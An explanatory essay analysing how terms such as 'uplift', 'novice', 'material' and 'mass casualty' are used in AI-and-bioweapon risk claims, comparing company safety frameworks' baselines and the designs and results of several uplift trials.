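# What "uplift", "novice", "meaningful assistance" and "mass casualty" mean in claims about AI and biological weapons

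## What do claims about AI and biological weapons say, and which words carry them?

A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin that someone releases on purpose to cause disease, incapacity or death. Since 2023, AI companies, governments and researchers have argued over whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help people with little training make one. They use "uplift" for the gain a person gets from AI and "novice" or "non-expert" for that person. They describe the size of the gain as "meaningful", "significant" or "material", and the resulting harm as "mass casualty" or "catastrophic". Each of these words has more than one sense in the debate. Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, writes of the "amorphous and confusing nature" of what people mean by AI-related biological risk.

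A typical claim is that "AI could give novices meaningful uplift towards a mass-casualty weapon." Official documents contain similar claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models "could meaningfully help novices develop such weapons" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Elsewhere, the report omits "meaningfully" and says only that the models "could assist novices in weapons development". This is a much weaker claim, because a chatbot that clears up a student's misreading of a textbook has assisted a novice. Most of the disagreement is about whether such assistance is meaningful.

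### Six things the sentence leaves open

A typical claim does not make clear what the speaker is comparing the AI's help with, which task the AI helps with, who gets the help, how much it helps, how much harm could result, or how sure the speaker is.

Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with AI and what a similar person can do without it. It therefore needs a baseline, the condition that the AI help is compared with. Bengio and colleagues' usual example is a person who has only the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares the help novices got from a new model, Beam, with the help they got from Kimi K3, an existing AI model. A finding that Beam helps no more than Kimi K3 would not show whether either model helps more than a search engine.

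The task matters as much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of steps from a harmful intention through an idea, data and a living agent to the agent's release, and access to information is usually only an early step. A model might greatly improve a person's written plan without improving their laboratory skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes gains in laboratory skill, which it calls "real uplift risk", from gains in knowledge.

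A novice is someone with little relevant training, though documents differ on how little. The effect of a model also depends on who uses it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting support but are still limited by their lack of skill, while organized groups can pool skills and equipment to put information to operational use. States may gain proportionally less because they start from a high level, but a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms where specialist staff and advanced laboratories are available.

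Claims usually describe the size of the gain with an adjective, such as "meaningful". Meaningful assistance is help large enough to matter for a decision, such as whether to release a model or put filters on it, so its meaning depends on which decision the speaker has in mind. Claims describe the scale of the harm with another adjective, "mass", but most speakers don't say how many casualties that means. Casualties, unlike fatalities, include people who are injured as well as those killed.

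The last element of these claims is the speaker's confidence, expressed in words such as "could" and "may" and in the phrase "cannot rule out". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it had added protections to one model because it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with "basic STEM backgrounds", meaning some grounding in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. This describes the limits of Anthropic's evidence, and it could be true whether the model gives a great deal of help or none. In the same essay, Anthropic placed the subject among low-probability, high-impact scenarios.

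These parts vary more or less independently. If each had only two readings, the sentence would have 64, some plainly true and others plainly false. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in anAmazon study titled *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, observe a similar problem in existing evaluations, which differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which threats they cover, what baseline they use, how they score results and what rule turns a score into a verdict.

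### Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and system cards

Much of the formal wording comes from AI companies' documents. A safety framework is a published policy in which a company links dangerous abilities to safeguards, usually by committing to certain precautions if a model can do a certain thing. A capability threshold is a description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Before releasing a model, the company tests it and compares the results with the threshold. It then reports the tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, which some companies call a model card.

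When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, tests had not produced definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold for weapons assistance. Anthropic switched on the stronger safeguards anyway, because it could not rule out that further testing would produce such evidence. The use of these safeguards therefore does not show that the model crossed the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Anthropic reviewed leading developers' published frameworks in July of that year and found that every one mentioned biological risk. However, the frameworks define their thresholds differently, so "above the threshold" does not mean the same thing at every company.

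Many of these documents group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN, so a claim about "CBRN uplift" need not be about biology at all. Gupta and colleagues tested one pre-release model in all four domains and confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one. Before Amazon added safeguards, someone could have truthfully said that this model gave novices uplift towards a CBRN weapon, and most listeners would probably have thought of a biological weapon.

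### Ambiguity, vagueness and the missing comparison

A claim of this kind can be unclear in different ways, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different repairs.

"Uplift" is the best example in this field of an ambiguous word, one with several separate meanings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, compares how leading organizations use the word and finds that their definitions contradict one another. RAND, an American research institute, applies it to any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it in connection with bad actors and harmful tasks. According to the guide, OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one version of a model to the next,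 with no human in the comparison. That account of OpenAI's usage seems too simple. Peppin and colleagues discuss a 2024 study in which OpenAI gave some people a model and the internet, gave others only the internet, and looked for uplift by comparing the two groups. OpenAI may well have used the word in both senses.

A vague word has a single meaning with unclear borders. "Material uplift", for example, means uplift big enough to matter, but the phrase doesn't specify how much that is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company's framework for using the phrase in its thresholds without specifying how much uplift is material. The company had named a way to measure uplift, by trials with and without the model, but the results can't show whether uplift is material until someone chooses a cutoff. Gupta and colleagues chose one for their own study, requiring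 a gain to pass a statistical test and amount to at least a tenth of the rating scale. That choice is reasonable, but a twentieth would fit the meaning of "material" just as well.

A sentence has a missing parameter when it leaves out something that one of its words requires. "The train arrived earlier", for example, is incomplete until someone adds what it was earlier than. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, many capability thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether the humans in the baseline already have AI. The same test result could then cross the threshold if the baseline is a person with a search engine, but fall short of it if the baseline is a person with last year's chatbot.

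A speaker can fix an ambiguity by choosing one sense, and can add a missing comparison in a few words. Vagueness is harder to fix, because someone has to draw a boundary and defend it against people who would draw it elsewhere. The guide suggests dropping the label "uplift study" and naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison instead. This would clarify much of the typical sentence, but not the amount of harm or the speaker's confidence, which no description of an experiment can supply.

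### Where the vocabulary came from

Much of this wording took hold in 2023. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) reported on a course exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ("Dual-use" describes knowledge that can serve both good and harmful ends.) Three groups of three or four people without a scientific background spent one hour asking chatbots to help them plan how to cause a pandemic. People with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part. The paper is based on the groups' own descriptions, given at the end, of what they had found.

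The exercise had no control group working without chatbots. Peppin and colleagues call the missing comparison with the internet "a critical baseline". The students could also use search engines on their own devices throughout, so the chatbots' contribution can't be separated from the web's. The students were not complete novices, since they had already heard experts lecture on biological risk.

The abstract nonetheless concludes that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" as soon as someone credibly identifies such agents, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". Later in the paper, Soice and colleagues write that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics", and they describe their work as a "qualitative classroom exercise", not a set of rigorous experiments. The statements are consistent, because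 the first is a forecast and the second concerns the present, but someone who read only the abstract would see only the forecast. Soice and colleagues also warn of many more individuals "capable of killing tens of millions". Three years later, Gupta and colleagues set their minimum for a mass-casualty attack at 100 casualties, a number that includes the injured and is at least 100,000 times smaller.

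The weakness in the comparison was known at the time. In the same month, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) treated as an open question whether then-current language models taught dual-use topics better than internet search engines. RAND then ran a study with an internet-only group and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans.

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which dealt with AI. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covered broadly trained models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The order defined neither "substantially" nor "non-experts", and gave no baseline for the barrier. Because the verbs are joined by "or", help with design alone would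 be enough. The definition was more precise about which models qualified. A model qualified if someone could easily modify it to show the ability, and it qualified even when the developer had fitted safeguards, so the definition depended on the model's abilities rather than on what its users could get out of it.

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the order he signed in June 2026 sorts advanced models by their cyber capabilities instead. The phrase about non-experts no longer has legal force, but company policies use much the same language.

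Those policies began to appear in the same period, with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Gupta and colleagues read the companies' frameworks as now largely sharing three requirements for a test of uplift: the users are non-experts, the help makes production and deployment of a weapon reliable, and the model gives expert-level instruction that adds up to a material gain. They also find that the companies differ substantially in how they apply such thresholds. The table shows how differently four texts fill in the six parts.

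| Part of the claim | Soice and colleagues, 2023 | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Anthropic, 2025 | Gupta and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with what | No comparison | Not stated | The internet | Public tools, in practice a search engine |
| At which task | Planning with chatbots for one hour | Designing, synthesizing, acquiring or using a weapon | Developing a weapon; trials of written plans | Writing an attack plan |
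| For whom | People with little or no laboratory training | "Non-experts" | People with "basic STEM backgrounds" | For biology, at least one college course in the life sciences but no completed major or minor |
| By how much | "Widely accessible" | "Substantially" | No amount stated | A statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale |
| Towards how much harm | A pandemic; tens of millions of deaths | CBRN weapons, no number | CBRN weapons, no number | At least 100 casualties |
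| How sure | "Suggest that" models "will" | The model has the ability, or someone could easily add it | "Could no longer confidently rule out" | A pass or fail by rules fixed in advance |

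## Compared with what is AI help an "uplift"?

The size of an uplift depends on the baseline as well as on the model. In an invented example, four groups of 100 people attempt the same task. Two people succeed with no tools, 20 with a search engine, 28 with search and an older AI model, and 30 with search and a new model. The reported uplift from the new model could then be 15 times if the baseline is no tools, 1.5 times if it is search alone, or about 1.07 times if it is search and the older model.

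Most of the "15 times" increase comes from search, so quoting that figure as the new model's uplift credits the model with gains from other tools. Search alone raises the number of successes from 2 to 20, a tenfold increase. The older model raises it by a further factor of 1.4 and the new one by a factor of 1.07, which together with the tenfold increase from search gives the factor of 15.

The choice of baseline also determines how many people a trial needs. By the usual formula, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, about two dozen people per group are enough to distinguish a success rate of 2% from one of 30%. Distinguishing 20% from 30% takes about 290 per group, and distinguishing 28% from 30% takes about 8,000. One of the largest studies of this kind, by Gupta and colleagues, had 139 participants in biology. A trial that compares a new model with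 a slightly older one will usually show no significant difference, even if both models help a great deal.

### The baselines in use

The simplest baseline is a person with no tools, but none of the company frameworks discussed here uses it. Listeners will probably assume this baseline when a speaker says that AI "helps novices" without naming a comparison. Researchers who run trials mostly use internet search as the baseline, as RAND and OpenAI did in their early experiments.

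AI companies measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its High threshold for biology and chemistry by comparing a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in a footnote to its threshold for novel weapons, uses a world whose best AI models date from 2023. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), also in a footnote, uses a world without generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images and other content. According to Gupta and colleagues, Meta includes existing AI in its baseline.

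| Baseline | Wording | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search | "internet access via a traditional search engine" | Control group of Gupta and colleagues at Amazon |
| Public research and tools | "other publicly available research or tools" | Definition of material uplift by Gupta and colleagues |
| Public tools, including AI | "textbooks, internet, existing AI" | Meta's framework, as quoted by Gupta and colleagues |
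| Tools of 2021 | "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | OpenAI, High threshold |
| AI models of 2023 | "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" | Anthropic, novel weapons only |
| No generative AI | "relative to a baseline without generative AI" | Google DeepMind, all misuse thresholds |
| None stated | "significantly help" | Anthropic, non-novel weapons |

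Companies revise these texts often. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. The latest version listed that summer on Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* was 3.1, dated April 17. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and its wording may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still applying the framework to Astra on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra*.

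Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and only the one for novel weapons, CB-2, states what a model's help is compared with. CB-1, for non-novel weapons, covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the spring 2026 wording of CB-2, which also spoke of significant help without naming an alternative. The paper reports that Anthropic conceded in April that, taken at face value, "many models already" gave such help. By July Anthropic had rewritten CB-2 to ask whether a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The footnote about 2023 explains "otherwise", so help that a 2023 model could already give no longer counts towards CB-2. Anthropic has not said whether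 such help counts towards CB-1.

Gupta and colleagues define material uplift by comparison with "publicly available" tools, which, read literally, include every chatbot on the market. However, their examples are internet search, open literature and community forums, and their control group used a search engine. A model could therefore count as providing material uplift over this much narrower set of tools but not over everything publicly available.

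A company can specify a baseline for one kind of risk but not for another. OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical weapons, but Anterola and colleagues find that neither of its thresholds for cyberattacks includes a baseline.

### People and the world as baselines

Most of these baselines are what a novice could have done with other tools, but Google DeepMind compares the harm to expect with the model to the harm to expect without generative AI. A model reaches the company's main threshold for CBRN weapons if the uplift it gives results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the footnote about generative AI is attached to the word "additional".

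Anterola and colleagues write this kind of comparison as a formula. For each route to an attack, the expected harm per year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all the routes.

A trial with volunteers can estimate only a change in P, or in a proxy for it. In another invented case, ten groups a year attempt an attack and AI raises their success rate from 20% to 30%, so expected successes rise from two to three a year. If easy access to AI also doubles the number of groups that try, expected successes rise from two to six. A trial would measure an uplift of 1.5 times in both cases. AI could also raise h without changing N or P, by helping a capable group do more damage.

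The world is therefore the more relevant baseline for policy, but it is much harder to measure. Anterola and colleagues worked out illustrative figures for cyberattacks, many of them based on their own assumptions, but concluded that the evidence for biology was too thin to support a number. A company that adopts a world baseline still has to test people or models and then judge what the results imply for the world.

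### Fixed and moving baselines

OpenAI and Anthropic use baselines fixed at 2021 and 2023, which don't change as technology improves. A moving baseline, such as Meta's "existing AI", rises with each new public tool. Google DeepMind's baseline is in between, because it permanently excludes generative AI but includes improvements in search engines, scientific literature and laboratory services.

A stronger model can show less uplift than a weaker one under a moving baseline. In the first example, the older model came out when the public had only search, and it raised successes from 20 to 28, a gain of 8. The new model raises them to 30, but the baseline now includes the older model, so the gain is 2. Someone comparing the two announcements might conclude that the danger had shrunk by three-quarters, although more people succeed than before.

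A fixed baseline avoids this. Measured against search alone, the gains are 8 and then 10, which correctly shows the direction of change. Results from different years stay comparable, and if one model crosses a threshold, any later model that is at least as capable also crosses it.

As the date of a fixed baseline recedes, nearly every new model will meet the threshold, including models weaker than those already in wide use, so the threshold can't be used to distinguish one release from another. Fixed baselines are also hard to reproduce. Testers can't give volunteers the internet of 2021, so they use today's search engines, which also return papers, videos and tutorials published since then. If that newer material makes the task easier, a control group in 2026 will do better than one in 2021 would have, and the trial will understate uplift over the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's threshold.

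OpenAI's text mixes the two kinds of baseline. OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other things, it is "net new", meaning that people cannot "currently" bring about the outcome with "existing tools and resources", without frontier AI. But its example of existing tools is those available as of 2021. The two baselines are equivalent only if nothing outside frontier AI has changed since 2021. That may have been nearly true when OpenAI wrote the sentence in 2025, but it becomes less true every year.

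A fixed baseline is better for measuring how far AI has changed what novices can do, because a moving one includes earlier models and so hides most of the change. But when a company is deciding whether to withhold one model, a fixed baseline overstates the difference that would make, because people will use the models that are already out.

### Marginal risk

The second question is about marginal risk, the risk that releasing one more model adds when others are already public. In the invented example, withholding the new model would reduce the number of people who succeed from 30 to 28. If strict safeguards also block many legitimate biologists, a company could reasonably say that they impede a lot of useful work and prevent little harm.

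Google DeepMind accepts this reasoning. When it judges whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. It writes that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, the marginal risk of its own release "is likely low". It applies the same logic to protecting a model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to run the model without restrictions.

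OpenAI sets stricter conditions. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

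Each company uses two baselines in the same document. It decides whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with older tools or with having no generative AI, and it decides how much protection the model needs partly by comparing it with rival models. Either company could therefore truthfully say that a model had crossed the threshold for weapons assistance and that releasing it added almost no risk, because the two statements use different baselines.

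Anthropic has moved in a similar direction for a related reason. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on all developers, and that if one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace. It therefore separates the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

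The main objection to comparing each model with the one before it is that risk can rise in steps that are each too small to trigger a response. Suppose that 20 people in 100 succeed with search, that each new model adds 2 to the number, and that companies act only on a gain of 5 or more. After ten releases, 40 people succeed, twice as many as at the start, but no company has had to act because each release added only 2. If companies had compared each model with search instead, the third release would have shown a gain of 6 and triggered a response.

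*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which covers 12 companies, similarly concludes that standards across the industry could weaken over time because several of the companies measure risk relative to competitors. One firm's lax release becomes part of the baseline for the next firm's release, which then becomes part of the baseline for later ones.

OpenAI's conditions deal with some of this. If two companies each promise to stay more protective than the other, they can't take turns undercutting each other. But the promise doesn't address the slow rise in capability, and the phrase "meaningfully increase the overall risk" doesn't set a date from which to measure the increase. If a company compares each relaxation only with the situation just before it, a series of small relaxations can still pass one at a time.

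The marginal argument also requires evidence, often missing, that the rival model is about as capable at the particular task, is available to the same people, and has weak safeguards. A model that could help with a weapon but reliably refuses adds little to what a malicious novice can do, so it shouldn't count fully toward the baseline. Google DeepMind recognizes this by asking about other models' safeguards as well as their abilities.

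Marginal risk is still a valid idea, because a company prevents less harm by withholding something that people can get elsewhere. But the argument is about one company's influence, and people often take it to be about how dangerous the technology is. A trial could measure both by giving one group search, a second group search and an existing model, and a third group search and the new model. Comparing the search-only group with the other two would show whether models of this kind call for safeguards, and comparing the two groups with models would show how much one company could achieve by acting alone.

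### Why a guide to trials avoids the word

The May 2026 guide *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses "AI evaluation RCT" as its main label, where RCT stands for randomized controlled trial. One of its reasons for avoiding "uplift" is that the word implies improvement. An effect can be positive, zero or negative, and a study that sets out to measure "uplift" has half announced its result. (The guide isn't perfectly consistent, and "uplift studies" turns up in it at least once.)

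The measured effect of AI help can also be negative. Gupta and colleagues report that in at least one of their four weapon domains, two ways of measuring the model's effect gave statistically significant changes in opposite directions, so by one measure the people with the model did worse. "Negative uplift" is an awkward name for this, and a reader could easily miss such a result in a summary of where uplift was found.

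The guide also criticizes the word "uplift" for having too many meanings. Even the Amazon study, whose researchers were careful, uses it for two different comparisons. Gupta and colleagues measured "generative" uplift by comparing plans that some people wrote with the model against a baseline of plans that other people wrote with a search engine. They measured "revisionist" uplift by having people write a plan with search on the first day and revise it with the model on the second, so the baseline was each person's own plan from the day before.

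In the second comparison, some of any improvement could come from extra time rather than AI help. The people who revised their plans had up to four more hours to work on them, and no group spent a second day revising with search alone. Gupta and colleagues require a gain on both measures before they call an uplift material, so extra time alone could not produce a positive verdict. It could still explain a gain in a report that cites only revisionist uplift.

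The guide turns its suggested replacement for the label into a template sentence. The researcher fills in the AI system, outcome, population, comparison, task, estimated change with a confidence interval (its margin of error) and study period, then states how far the result applies. According to the guide, a claim that doesn't fit this template has usually gone beyond its evidence. "The model gave novices uplift" doesn't fit, because it leaves out the task, the comparison and the size of the change. A claim that fits is specific enough for readers to see what would contradict it, as in this invented finding: among first-year biology students writing plans, access to the model raised experts' ratings by an estimated 1 point out of 10 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.6), compared with a search engine without AI answers, over a single six-hour session; applying this to other people, tasks or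 models would need further evidence.

### Is a search engine still a baseline without AI?

That example now needs the words "without AI answers" because search results have changed. When RAND ran its trial on models from the summer of 2023, ordinary search results were mostly lists of links. Google and other search companies now put AI-written answers above the links, so a control group with "internet only" may see text from a language model even if no one in the group opens a chatbot.

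If people in the control group also get help from AI, the measured difference shrinks, which the guide treats as a threat to the whole comparison. In the first example, 20 people in 100 succeed with plain search and 30 in 100 with the new model. If 40 of the 100 people in the search group get equally good help from AI answers, that group's expected number of successes rises from 20 to 24. The apparent uplift falls from 1.5 times to 1.25 times, though the model is exactly as useful as before. The guide recommends monitoring what participants use and, where people might share tools or answers, assigning each team or class as a whole to one condition.

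Researchers can switch off AI answers, block chatbot sites and log what people open. Gupta and colleagues specified a "traditional" search engine, which suggests that they had this problem in mind. These measures cannot remove all AI influence, because many ordinary web pages now contain text written by a model, and participants still know what they have already learned from chatbots. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance chatbot experience across their groups, which keeps the comparison fair but does not remove the effect of that experience.

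Search with AI answers left on is also a legitimate baseline. It is close to what a novice in 2026 would actually have, so it suits a question about marginal risk. But it does not match Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI, or OpenAI's baseline of 2021. Search with AI answers turned off is closer to those, but fewer and fewer people search that way. If researchers call both conditions "internet search", a null result from 2026 can look like a replication of one from 2023, even though the 2026 control group may have had more capable AI than the 2023 trial was testing.

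## Which task is the AI helping with, and how is the gain counted?

Two trials from February 2026 got seemingly contradictory results, and the most obvious difference between them is the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices solved problems on a computer ("in silico"), and those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices worked in a laboratory, and those with AI completed a set of tasks slightly less often than those with only the internet. The models were largely the same, and both control groups searched the web without AI answers.

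People use "uplift" for gains in at least four outcomes: answering questions, writing a plan, doing laboratory work and completing an attack. A gain in one doesn't always bring a gain in another. For example, someone can learn to answer questions about growing cells and still fail to keep them alive. Researchers have measured the effect of AI on answers, plans and laboratory work. No study measures its effect on completing an attack, and no ethical study could. Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody has observed a success rate for the full sequence of steps even without AI, because the modern record contains almost no sophisticated biological attacks. Any claim that AI helps people carry out attacks is therefore an inference from one of the other outcomes.

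### Answering questions

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a scientific background worked through six of the sets over two months, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next. The other 47, who could program, worked on longer design and coding problems, each either with AI or without it. The time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours. People working with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers.

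Novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The gain varied a lot between tests. On a test of virology troubleshooting, their average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the 22.2% that experts scored without AI. On a test about handling human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, also above the experts' score. On general laboratory methods, novices with AI scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%.

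These gains are large, but they partly reflect answers that people could copy from a model without understanding them. About 80% of participants with AI asked a model directly for the answer at least once, and models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On the laboratory methods test, the models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the novices with AI. Copying may not matter if the answer is all a person needs, but understanding matters a great deal if they then have to carry out a procedure and notice when it is going wrong.

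On one task, a long virology design problem, AI made no significant difference (53.4% with AI, 58.2% without). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on other tasks may have come from finding and sorting information, and a novice who already has the right document would gain less from AI.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and can't easily write down, such as recognizing by eye that cells are unhealthy. Scores on computer tasks are good evidence about expertise that can be written in an answer, but weak evidence about tacit knowledge. Zhang and colleagues describe AI's effect in physical laboratories as an open question.

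### Writing a plan

The parts of an attack plan have to fit together, so a set of correct answers is not enough. In RAND's 2024 exercise, the best-known early test, teams role-playing attackers wrote plans using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and experts judged how viable the plans were. Compared with the internet alone, average scores were slightly lower with one of the two models RAND tested and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant.

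RAND's result is now mainly of historical interest, since the models dated from the summer of 2023. Their safeguards were on and participants ran into refusals, so the exercise tested what people could get out of a model with safeguards. Anterola and colleagues list the result beside GPT-4o in a table of results by model, although GPT-4o did not exist when RAND ran the exercise.

In planning studies, nobody carries out the plan, so its viability is a matter of expert opinion, and better models would not change that. Anterola and colleagues also note that RAND scored each plan as a whole, without estimating the chance of success at each stage. A model might greatly improve one part of a plan but leave a fatal flaw in another, and the overall score might hardly change. Amazon's study and most company trials also score written work, so the same caution applies to them.

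### Doing laboratory work

Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial of laboratory work so far. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

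Participants attempted five tasks using low-risk materials: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the three "core" tasks, which together model the main steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received the goals and safety training but no other instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

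Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, which means that if AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about 76% of the time.

The results for single tasks, by contrast, mostly favor the group with AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports higher success with AI on four of the five tasks: measuring liquids (82% against 78%), growing cells (69% against 55%), producing the virus (18% against 12%) and measuring RNA (10% against 7%). The group with AI did slightly worse on assembling DNA (16% against 18%). None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants,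 although the difference for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025). People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI raised the odds of getting further. This suggests that AI helped people to start and to get past early obstacles, even if few of them finished. But 21 of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not separate tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has also completed the four before it, so a few extra people who get far raise their group's completion rate at every step they pass. The result also depends on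 how researchers divide a task into steps. For virus production, a larger share of the AI group completed every step, but a very slightly smaller share (13.0% against 13.2%) reached the halfway milestone chosen in advance, which required more than the matching step did.

The participants' experience helps explain why the gains were smaller than in the computer trial. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

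Even this trial involved much less than making a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to carry them out as one continuous project. A person who "completed the workflow" had therefore passed three separate tests without building a virus from start to finish.

### "Real" uplift at Los Alamos

The distinction between gains in knowledge and "real" gains in laboratory skill comes from a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* defines "real uplift" as AI raising an untrained person's practical skills enough for them to perform a complex technical task competently. The distinction is sound, but the label wrongly implies that a gain in knowledge is imaginary. "Laboratory uplift" would be a better term. The definition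 also requires competence, so someone who improves from hopeless to poor does not reach "real uplift", though they would count as uplifted in most other studies.

The researchers recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience for a three-day task, which was to get harmless bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. An expert offered help to anyone who got stuck, and people who failed could try again.

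The size of the gain depends on which result one counts. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished all three days, compared with one of the five without, so AI seems to triple the success rate. After two attempts, the totals were four and three, a gain of a third. The final chemical test showed that one finisher in each group had not made the protein, which lowered the totals to three and two. These counts are correct, but none gives a reliable estimate of the gain, because with groups this small, chance alone would give the AI group at least as large a first-attempt lead about one time in four.

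The Los Alamos pilot was meant mainly to work out how to run such studies, and its observations may be more useful than its totals. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. An exam on laboratory methods would not have revealed this mistake, because it concerned the specific equipment in front of the volunteers.

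Based on the pilot, the researchers also recommended tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that there is room for AI to make a difference. But in the study by Hong and colleagues, the core tasks were so hard that almost nobody completed them with AI either, which left only nine successes to compare. A good task for measuring uplift has to be hard for the control group but feasible for at least some people with help, and researchers can't be sure in advance that a task meets both conditions.

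### Ratios and percentage points

Researchers can express the same gain as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. If the success rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, it doubles but increases by only 0.1 percentage points. If it rises from 40% to 60%, it grows by only half, but 20 more people in every 100 succeed. Gains from a low starting rate tend to look more impressive as ratios, and gains from a high starting rate as differences.

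Counting a gain as a ratio or in percentage points can change which of two gains is larger. On the virology test used by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised the average score 5.4-fold, or by 23 percentage points. On the pathogen test, it raised the score 4.0-fold, or by 31 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues single out the pathogen test as the most extreme case, but its gain is the larger of these two only in percentage points.

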